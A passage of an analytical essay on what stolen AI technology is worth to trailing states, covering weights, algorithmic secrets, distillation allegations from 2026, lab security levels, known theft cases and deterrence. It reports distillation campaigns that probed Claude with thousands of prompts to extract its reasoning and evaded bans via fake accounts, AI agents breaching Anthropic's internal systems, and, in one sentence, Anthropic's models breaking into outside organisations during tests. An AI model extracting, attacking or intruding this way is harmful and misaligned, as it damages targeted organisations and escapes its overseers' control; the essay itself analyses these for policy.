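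This decision probably contributed less to the decline of Soviet computing than critics have claimed. Soviet factories also struggled to make reliable components, which would have held back any design, and some domestic work continued, with the BESM-6 staying in production for many years. We can't know what Soviet designers would have achieved if the government had backed them instead. But Robert Farley, writing about Soviet technology theft more broadly on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, says that the Soviet Union had continual trouble using what it stole and that its acquisitions often led to technical dead ends.

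A copied bomb stayed useful longer than a copied computer. A bomb that worked in 1945 was still a formidable weapon in 1949, but a computer design lost much of its value once the leader replaced it. A country that copied one computer therefore had to copy the next one too, with fewer designers used to starting from scratch.

### Why complex weapons resist copying

The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that modern weapons have become much harder to imitate. As weapons grew more complex, building them depended more on the experience of design teams and suppliers, which is hard to steal. A state without a similar industry cannot fill the gaps in what it steals.

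Gilli and Gilli compared two attempts at imitation. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships to match Britain's new *Dreadnought* within a few years. A century later, China tried to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. China had far more information than Germany had, including data from extensive cyber-espionage, but they judged that its J-20 still fell short, particularly in its engines.

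One fighter is a narrow test of such a broad claim. A state can counter an advanced aircraft without copying it, for example by threatening its airfields with missiles. For a government deciding whether to steal, the relevant comparison is between the J-20 and the aircraft China would have built in the same time without any stolen data. The J-20 may be much better than that aircraft even if it is worse than the F-22. The Soviet bomb shows that a state can copy a complex technology when it has the scientists and is willing to build the industry.

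Despite these replies, states still need domestic skill, and older cases support this. When the United States trailed Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, its agents there looked for skilled workers as well as machines, because somebody had to run and maintain the machines. Kao and Tadepalli recount that the American chemical industry later reached the frontier by hiring German chemists who brought trade secrets with them.

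People who know a technology can explain what the documents leave out, but a government has to trust them enough to use their help. A lack of trust limited how useful even the Soviet Union's own atomic spies were after they moved there. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* mentions George Koval and Oscar Seborer as examples, both of whom had worked inside the American programme.

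## What stolen AI technology is worth to a trailing state

The Soviet Union could use the American bomb design because it had physicists who understood the design and was willing to build the reactors. A state that steals AI technology also has to supply whatever else it needs to use that technology, which depends on what it steals.

| Target | Effect on the state's own research | What the state still needs | Closest substitute |
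|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a released model | Replaces its best model | Chips and electricity to run the copy | Open-weight models, or paid access through a middleman |
| Weights of an unreleased model | Replaces its best model, but may speed up research | The same, plus chips for experiments | None |
| Algorithmic secrets | Add to it | Engineers, chips and a research programme to improve | Hiring, published papers, its own experiments |
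| A rival model's outputs | Add to it, and replace some of the work of making training data | A good model of its own and chips to train it | Outputs of open-weight models |

### A copy of a model already on sale

Training a leading AI model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the cost keeps rising. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reported that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. But training produces a file, and a copy of that file works as well as the original. This is the basic reason to see theft as an equaliser, since a state too poor to train such a model might still be able to afford to steal one.

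But a stolen model's value to a thief depends on how much better it is than whatever the thief could use instead, not on what it cost to make. Suppose that a leading model would be worth $500 million to a trailing state, and that an attempt to steal it costs $50 million and succeeds 30% of the time. If the state has no alternative, the attempt gains it $100 million on average, after costs. If the state can download a free model that gives it 90% of the benefit, a successful theft adds only $50 million. The attempt then brings in $15 million on average, for a net loss of $35 million.

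These numbers are invented, but free models are close behind. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by about three months in early December 2026. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an overview from the think tank SCSP, puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158 on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. Stolen weights are worth more in fields where free models are further behind, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months.

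A state may also be able to rent access to a model it would otherwise steal. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. But according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba gained access through fraudulent accounts and used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and study new model architectures. Claude ran on Anthropic's chips, whereas a stolen copy would have used Alibaba's own.

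Stealing a copy still has some advantages over renting access. The developer cannot cut off the thief's access or watch what the thief does with the model. The thief can also train away the safeguards. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists this as one motive for theft, with mass surveillance and weapons development as possible uses. An intelligence service might care more about secrecy and control than about a few points on a benchmark. But it could get both from an open-weight model, so stealing again gains it only the difference in quality.

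Banerjee, who describes the list as hastily written, also considers how a thief might make money. Selling public access to a stolen model would not work for a state like Russia, which lacks the chips and the scale to undercut OpenAI. If the model was better than anything on sale, its original owner could release it and run it more cheaply. Other states might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but Banerjee doubts the weights are worth much to them, partly because free models are only a few months behind.

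The free alternative to theft may not last, because the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models could stop. If the House committee is right that much of China's apparent progress came from American models, free models make theft less attractive partly because Chinese companies have already taken American technology. Better protection of American models could then weaken future free models and make stolen weights more valuable.

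### What the weights do not teach

A thief also learns little from the weights about how to build the next model. Banerjee points out that they reveal little beyond the architecture, which is the layout of the model's calculations. They do not show how the laboratory chose its training data or which expensive ideas it tried and dropped. Like the Soviet Union with IBM's computers, a state that relied on stolen weights would have to steal the next model too.

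Other stolen software can reveal much more than model weights. Anthropic describes how hackers whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage stole the development kit for a drone's vision system. After several days, they had recovered the system's architecture, parts and suppliers, along with details of an unannounced product. People write that kind of software for other people to work with, whereas model weights are billions of unlabelled numbers produced by an automatic process.

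If a laboratory trained a model on its own internal documents, a thief who stole the weights could question the model about them. A commenter on Banerjee's post doubts that current models contain such secrets, but thinks a thief might be able to work out some of the training data from the weights. Banerjee also expects that anyone who stole the weights would probably have taken many algorithmic secrets on the way. The value of the weights alone may therefore understate what a thief gains from a real break-in.

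### Why a stolen model needs chips

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI. A state that steals the technology can copy the capability but still has to obtain the chips.

By Epoch AI's count, the United States had 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%. Suppose each percentage point is one unit of computing power, and the leader's model does 1.5 times as much useful work per unit as the trailing state's own. The leader can then do 108 units of work and the trailing state 10. Stealing the model would raise the trailing state's output by half, to 15, which is a lot for one theft, but the leader would still do more than seven times as much.

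Bengio and colleagues explain that developers now improve their models by letting them use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering, with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. This makes that limit tighter, because a thief with few chips would have to let the model work through fewer steps or use it on fewer problems. The copy could therefore do worse than the owner's version even with identical weights.

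Some uses, however, need few chips. A handful of copies might be enough to search one important system for flaws or to advise a weapons laboratory, and most states that could steal a model could probably run that many. For these tasks, theft comes much closer to making the two sides equal. Theft helps least when a government wants AI to do a large part of the country's work, because that takes as many copies as it can run.

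### A model the leader has not released

Nobody can download or rent a model that a laboratory keeps to itself, and Banerjee thinks stolen weights are worth most in this case, provided the model speeds up AI research. In Banerjee's example, OpenAI is internally using a future model that makes its research five times as fast. A lagging country that steals the model gets the same boost and a much better chance of leaping ahead in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.

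How much a stolen model is worth depends on how the race ends. *Against racing to AGI* describes the view that once AI can greatly accelerate AI research, AGI is close, and with it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else, but questions whether the winner could dominate the others. If that view is right, a state that is behind at the critical moment may never get another chance, so it would do almost anything to get the model. If AGI gives no such advantage, the others may catch up in time, and the theft is worth only the months it saves.

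Even in the first case, the theft does not put the thief ahead, because the leader still has the model and more chips to run it on. If the leader has 72 units of computing power and the thief has 10, the leader can use just a fifth of its total for AI research and still be using 14.4 units, more than the thief's entire supply. Even by using everything it had, the thief could match the leader only if the leader put about 14% or less of its computing power into research.

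The comparison looks better for the thief if we compare it with a single American laboratory, since the laboratories compete with one another. A laboratory with 15% of the American total would have 10.8 units. A trailing state that put all its chips into one project would be nearly level with that laboratory, and could pull ahead if the laboratory used many of its chips to serve customers or paused for safety tests. I think this is the best version of the argument that theft could let a trailing state leap ahead, but it works only if the government is willing to take chips from nearly all its other companies.

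The thief might not get the full boost to its research either. Suppose a project takes ten months, with five spent thinking and writing code and five spent waiting for experiments to run. If the stolen model does the thinking and coding five times as fast, the project takes six months, so research is less than twice as fast. If a shortage of chips means eight of the ten months are spent waiting, the project still takes 8.4 months. The states with the most reason to steal such a model may therefore get the smallest boost from it.

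### Methods that make every chip go further

Algorithmic secrets are different because they can partly make up for missing chips. Suppose the leader has a method that halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. Its 72 units then do the work of 144, which is 14.4 times what the trailing state can do with 10. If the trailing state steals the method, its 10 units do the work of 20 and the ratio falls to 7.2. In this simple example, the theft removes only the part of the gap that came from better methods, so the difference in chips remains.

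The stolen model in the earlier example also left the leader doing about seven times as much. But the state can keep using a stolen method to train new models, at least until the leader finds a better one, whereas stolen weights don't improve. A government that expects a long competition should therefore usually prefer methods to weights.

Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks. This probably makes secrets more useful to a state with few chips, since it could apply a stolen technique to a model it already has without repeating the initial training. But adding computing power to that training continues to help, so the state would still need chips.

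Using methods also takes more skill than using weights. Someone has to recognise which of the leader's thousands of internal documents matter, adapt the code to different chips and notice when a result is wrong. A programme already close to the frontier is likely to gain more from this material than a weak one, as the East German case suggested.

The value of a stolen method is hard to estimate because nobody knows how soon the thief would have discovered it anyway. For example, the theft saves a month if a good team would have had the same idea a month later.

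### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation costs less than a break-in and yields more than simply using the rival's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how a company can ask the stronger model to write out the reasoning behind an answer, so that its own model learns the steps as well as the result. The company can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts or write tens of thousands of practice tasks for it.

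The answers themselves can be cheap. If an exchange contains 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a million tokens cost $20, then 151 million exchanges, the largest number in any of the 2026 allegations, would cost about $6 million. The real price could be several times higher or lower, but the total would still be small next to the cost of training a leading model from scratch.

The buyer still needs a model good enough to learn from the answers, engineers who know what to ask, and chips for the training. Anthropic argues that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, so export controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training. The company supports those controls and has an interest in the conclusion, but the point seems right. Distillation mostly adds to an existing research programme, so it is less useful to a state that hardly has one.

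Companies can also distil models themselves, so a government that wants them to do so doesn't have to move money from research to its intelligence service. Much of the cost would also look like ordinary research spending. This makes it hard to say what share of a trailing state's effort goes into taking technology.

### What American companies and agencies alleged in 2026

Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic and count exchanges with its own models.

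| Published | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | About 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million, from May to July |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap, so we shouldn't add them. Anthropic made the June accusation in a letter to US senators, and said that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used about 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). It called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on Claude (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). By September, Anthropic was reporting more than five times as many exchanges as in June.

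Anthropic says the Alibaba campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. A fixed instruction in each request made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered, and Alibaba used the results to train several versions of its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another set. An unnamed laboratory tried over 12,000 ways of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning, then built a larger campaign around the few that worked.

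Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of secretly using Claude instead of Kimi to answer some of Moonshot's users and keeping the exchanges for training. Anthropic says it has found campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February.

In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say that it significantly cuts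 the time and money they need to train a leading model.

These serious claims come from people with access to good evidence, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its counts. Several companies can also share one network of fake accounts, which must make it harder to say who sent what. For example, Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in one of the pools that Alibaba used.

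The agencies' dates are not always consistent either. They describe DeepSeek as collecting data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, so the original R1, released that January, could not have been trained on their outputs, though later DeepSeek models could have been. The list of sources for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

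The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. That may be so, but the figure also excludes DeepSeek's earlier research, since it covers only the final training run. Even without distillation, comparing it with an American laboratory's whole budget would be unfair.

### What the accused answered

Moonshot's best-known reply to Kratsios's accusation came from an employee, Randy Xian. He pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot had trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

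Xian's timeline is a good argument against the view that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable. But it doesn't rule out a last stage of training on Fable's answers, which takes much less time than training a whole model. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, in or before early 2026, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The timeline also doesn't cover the older Claude models that, according to the agencies, Moonshot had been distilling since 2025.

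Shen reports that several AI experts outside the company also called the US accusations "political" or "reckless". They argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so training on it is not theft of intellectual property. Their argument could affect a court's decision, but it doesn't change how much a trailing state gains.

Alibaba had not responded to the June accusation when Chen and Zhang reported on it for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). They quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder". According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer questions about the September advisory either.

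The Chinese government responded in two different ways. The foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The commerce ministry also called them groundless, but defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This defence does not really address the American complaint, which is about false identities and lack of permission.

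### How much capability distillation transfers

Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation gave "significant uplift" in areas such as coding and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that the gains can spread to subjects that barely appear in the exchanges, because a model that reasons better does better at most things. This is the most direct evidence available, and it makes a real benefit quite likely, but "significant" could mean a gain of a few weeks or of a year.

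The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained. In the February figures, MiniMax had nearly 90 times as many as DeepSeek, but it probably didn't learn 90 times as much. Ten thousand well-chosen problems with full reasoning may be worth more than millions of routine requests. Some of the traffic was also ordinary use of Claude as a tool, which produces finished work but not necessarily training data.

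On the benchmark index that SCSP uses, China trailed the United States by roughly 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025. Most of that period came before the campaigns that the agencies describe, which suggests that China had other ways to catch up. But R1 brought the gap down to about 3 points, and the agencies say DeepSeek trained R1 partly on distilled data.

The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the alleged campaigns continued. Distillation was evidently not enough to keep China from falling further behind, although the gap might have grown more without it. SCSP warns that benchmarks cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of China's own engineering.

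US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a stronger conclusion in September, according to ABC News: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." This is roughly right for a company that only imitates, since its model has nothing better to learn from than the model it copies. It is less convincing for a company that also trains its model on problems with checkable answers, because the model can learn from its own correct solutions and may surpass the one it copied. Chinese companies also do their own research, so distillation need not limit what they achieve.

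A rival can distil only the models it can access. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, two of its models that are not available to the general public. If leading laboratories keep more of their best models to themselves, a trailing state will gain less from distillation and have more reason to try to steal the weights.

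## What theft costs: defences, detection and retaliation

In Hirshleifer's model, a state that takes more from its rival pays only with the production it gives up. Nobody arrests its agents or stops selling it chips. A real state has to count those risks too, so a theft is worth attempting only if

chance of success × gain > cost of the attempt + chance of detection × penalty

Detection here includes identifying who was responsible, since a leader cannot punish an unknown thief. The penalty is whatever harm the thief would have avoided by not stealing.

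The earlier $50 million attempt, with a 30% chance of stealing a model worth $500 million, gains the thief $100 million on average before any punishment. If the leader has a 40% chance of identifying the thief, the attempt is still profitable on average as long as the penalty is below $250 million. If better security cuts the chance of success to 20% and raises the chance of identifying the thief to 60%, any penalty above about $83 million makes the attempt unprofitable. The leader can then deter the same theft with a third of the punishment.

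### How well laboratories guard their models

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, set out a common scale for laboratory security. Its five levels are defined by the kind of attacker that a laboratory could probably stop.

| Level | The laboratory could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
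| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

On this scale, a routine state operation involves roughly a hundred specialists working for a year with up to $10 million. A top-priority operation involves roughly a thousand working for several years with up to $1 billion. A state would need a top-priority operation to have a good chance of stealing the weights of a model at level 4. If the operation cost $600 million, a model worth $500 million would not be worth stealing, even if success were certain and the state went unpunished.

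Laboratories do not publish where they stand on the scale, according to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights hosted by the research group FAR.AI. Probably none has reached level 5. The first version of a detailed standard for that level, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out only in 2026, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach it. We should therefore assume that the most capable intelligence services could steal a leading model if they made it a top priority, though few trailing states have such a service.

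Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways they could leak, and a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of these secrets. A laboratory can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but its researchers have to discuss their methods to do their work. Stealing methods is therefore probably more likely to succeed than stealing weights, and less likely to be detected.

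### Whether AI helps thieves or guards

AI reduces the resources needed for an attack, and Nevo expects it to increasingly empower attackers who have few. States already use AI in attacks. In *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, Chowdhary (2026) recalls Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 organisations.

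Newer models are much better at cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute judged Anthropic's Mythos substantially more capable of attack than any model it had tested before, according to The Next Web (2026). In a test Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies, Mythos found weaknesses in highly secure government systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

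That test can also count as good news for defenders, because the agencies learned of the weaknesses before an enemy did. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, and Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. A leader that uses those months to repair its systems can stay ahead of thieves who rely on weaker models. But it has to make the repairs quickly and keep unauthorised people from using the restricted model. Anthropic did not fully manage to keep them out. Unauthorised people were able to use Mythos in the spring of 2026, as Tom's Hardware recounted from a Bloomberg report, though using the model is not the same as having a copy of its weights.

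AI probably helps weak thieves more than strong ones. A leading intelligence service already employed people who could find obscure flaws, whereas a poorer state can now get some of that skill from a model it downloads for free. This makes theft easier to attempt, especially for the states that the paradox of power is about. Whether it also makes them more likely to succeed depends on how fast the laboratories improve their defences.

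### What thieves are known to have taken

None of the best-known cases of 2026 is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. The fullest public account of AI theft concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He copied more than 2,000 pages about the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models, starting in May 2022, around the time a Chinese start-up was recruiting him. He later founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and told investors that it could reproduce Google's system.

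In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The judge wrote that the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

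Ding received a sentence of one year minus a day and must pay Google more than $189,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). That article reports a fine of $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports $2,500. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

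The second case is much less clear. On 9 October 2026 US authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company regularly used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Staff found the recorder about two days after someone installed it. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

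Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November to the only charge, intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison (凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026)). A judge then allowed his release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, his home country. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026)). So far the case is an accusation against one person, and nobody has shown that a state was involved.

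The third case was a test by Cathedral, a security start-up only months old, under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who look for flaws. In less than 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agents found a way into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems. Chowdhary reports that, by Cathedral's account, the agents reached salaries and job offers, meeting transcripts, and internal messages that discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they did not reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights.

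Anthropic also says that Cathedral tried for days to break into Anthropic's own software without success, and got in only through another company's product. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The two companies still disagree about how serious the findings are and whether Cathedral followed the rules. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report for the Washington Post. He thought the researchers had found a major problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better (凤凰网, 2026, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统*).

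An unnamed US official worried that if "a bunch of kids" could carry out the intrusion, China might not be far behind. The group had raised $160 million, according to Tangermann, but many intelligence services have more than that. The intrusion fits RAND's distinction between weights and methods quite well, because the group did not reach the weights but did reach conversations about advanced models, where people might well mention an unpublished method.

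### Thefts that nobody reports

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice the theft. Ding was arrested nearly two years after he first copied files. When Anthropic found in July 2026 that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, two of the organisations told the company that they had not detected the break-ins (Fortune (2026)). Victims that do notice may say nothing, to protect their share price or their customers' trust, and a government may keep quiet so that it can keep watching the spy.

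What we can infer from the lack of a confirmed case depends on how likely thefts are to become public. Suppose each theft of a leading model's weights had a 30% chance of becoming public within a year. The chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.7³, or 34%, with three thefts and about 3% with ten. The lack of a confirmed case would then be decent evidence against frequent theft, but weak evidence against one or two. If the chance of exposure were only 5%, ten thefts would all stay secret 60% of the time.

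The cases that become public are also a biased sample, because careless thieves are easier to catch. A theft as disorganised as Ding's doesn't show that a trailing state would gain little from stealing AI secrets, or that a laboratory would catch a professional. A state that steals knows its own record better than anyone else does, but it may not learn for years that the leader noticed a theft and has been feeding its source useless material since.

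### Prosecutions and sanctions

The maximum sentence for seven counts of stealing trade secrets is 70 years, and Ding received less than one year. Even a severe sentence would punish the person who did the copying, not a government that employed them. Such a government may have to pay recruits more if they expect long sentences, but spies who act out of conviction, as most of the Soviet atomic spies did, may not ask for more money.

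The law firm Foley thinks sanctions may make a difference because American courts often cannot reach whoever benefits from a theft abroad (Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*). The United States first imposed sanctions under its law against trade-secret theft in February 2026. In October it used the law against both Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that had bought a stake in Zhisuan, along with three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Americans may not invest in the five or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds (China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)).

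This penalty at least falls on people who hoped to profit. An investor who might lose access to American money has a reason to ask a founder where the technology came from. But the sanctions came more than four years after Ding began copying, and they do little harm to China as a whole. China's commerce ministry still called them "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). If the leading state expects those measures to hurt, it may hesitate to impose stronger sanctions.

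For an intelligence service, the worst consequence of detection is often the loss of its source. East Germany gained from espionage only while its informants kept sending information, and a well-placed informant took years to develop. A state that loses such an informant by stealing a model that will be out of date in six months also loses the methods the informant would have supplied later.

### Export controls and closed doors

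Restricting chips would hurt a trailing state far more than the sanctions against Zhisuan. In the earlier example, a stolen method let a state's 10 units of computing power do the work of 20. If the leader responds by cutting off supplies and the state is left with 7 units, they do the work of 14, so the state still gains from the theft. With 5 units it gains nothing, and with fewer it is worse off than if it had not stolen.

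The United States, however, already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, for reasons that go beyond theft. China faces these controls whether or not it steals, so they cannot deter it from stealing. To discourage theft, the United States would need something else it could withhold, or it would have to offer to relax the controls if the theft stopped. That offer would be hard to carry out because the United States could never be sure that the theft had stopped.

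Theft may also make laboratories more secretive. Kao and Tadepalli found little sign of this among the American firms they studied, but AI laboratories already withhold some things, as Anthropic did with Mythos and with the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment.

In the simple version of Gan's diffusion model, the gap settled at six months. If greater secrecy cut the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month from 13% to 10%, the gap would settle at (1 − 0.2)/0.1, or eight months. A single theft that brought the follower four months closer but provoked this secrecy would set it back more than it helped, because the benefit would fade within about a year while the extra two months of lag would be permanent.

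Secrecy affects every trailing state, including those that steal nothing. If ten states learn from the leader's published work, a state whose theft provokes the leader into publishing less bears only part of the damage. Each therefore has a reason to steal more than is good for the group. Secrecy also hurts the leader, because its researchers learn from what other laboratories publish.

### Sabotage and military action

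*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes a much harsher form of deterrence, called mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that seems about to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable its project, first by covert sabotage and, if that fails, perhaps by attacking its data centres. This threat applies mainly to a state that is pulling ahead, so a laggard could slow the leader down instead of stealing its technology to catch up. But a laggard that stole an unreleased model and used it to speed up its own research could become a target too.

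Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence, the decisive military advantage it would give the winner, also makes the race dangerous, because it gives rivals strong reasons to use force before anyone wins. The same reasoning applies to theft. The belief that superintelligence would be decisive makes an unreleased model extremely valuable to a thief, but it also makes the owner willing to do almost anything to stop the thief from using it, so the gain and the penalty in the condition rise together.

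Even a very small chance of war can outweigh the gain from stealing a model. If a theft carried a 1% risk of a conflict that would cost the thief $1 trillion, the expected cost would be $10 billion, 20 times the $500 million that the model in the earlier example was worth. The risk also doesn't depend entirely on the thief's intentions, because a leading state that discovers an intruder in its data centre may not be able to tell whether the intruder came to copy the model or to destroy it.

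Judging by history, states rarely go to war over stolen secrets. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953 for their part in Soviet atomic spying, but it did not attack the Soviet Union. By the time the couple were arrested, the Soviet Union had its own bomb, so the theft had helped to protect it from retaliation. A stolen AI model would give the same protection only if the thief could quickly turn it into military power, which would be difficult for a state short of chips.

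### Whether a poorer state has less to lose

A poor state has some reasons to fear punishment less than a rich one. It may have little trade for the leading state to cut off, and it may already be under sanctions for other reasons, as North Korea has been for two decades. It has few secrets worth stealing in return. It also cannot lose more than it has, so beyond some point a larger threat does not deter it further.

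There are equally good reasons to think a poorer state has more to fear from retaliation. A penalty of $200 million is 2% of a $10 billion AI budget but 20% of a $1 billion one. A poorer state often has to buy its chips and rent its cloud computing from the leader's companies, which gives the leader an easy way to punish it. Its spies probably have less training and worse equipment, so they fail and get caught more often. The threat of punishment is also easier to believe because the leader risks little by punishing a small state, whereas punishing China could bring countermeasures.

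Most of these reasons concern how much a state depends on the leader rather than how poor it is, so they conflict less than they seem to. For example, two trailing states might have the same budget and the same 30% chance of success and 40% chance of detection as in the first example, where theft was worth attempting only if the penalty was below $250 million. One trades little with the leader and is already under sanctions, so detection would cost it only another $50 million, and it would gain $80 million on average by trying. The other runs its AI programme on chips and cloud services from the leader's companies and would lose $400 million if they cut it off, so it would lose $60 million on average by trying.
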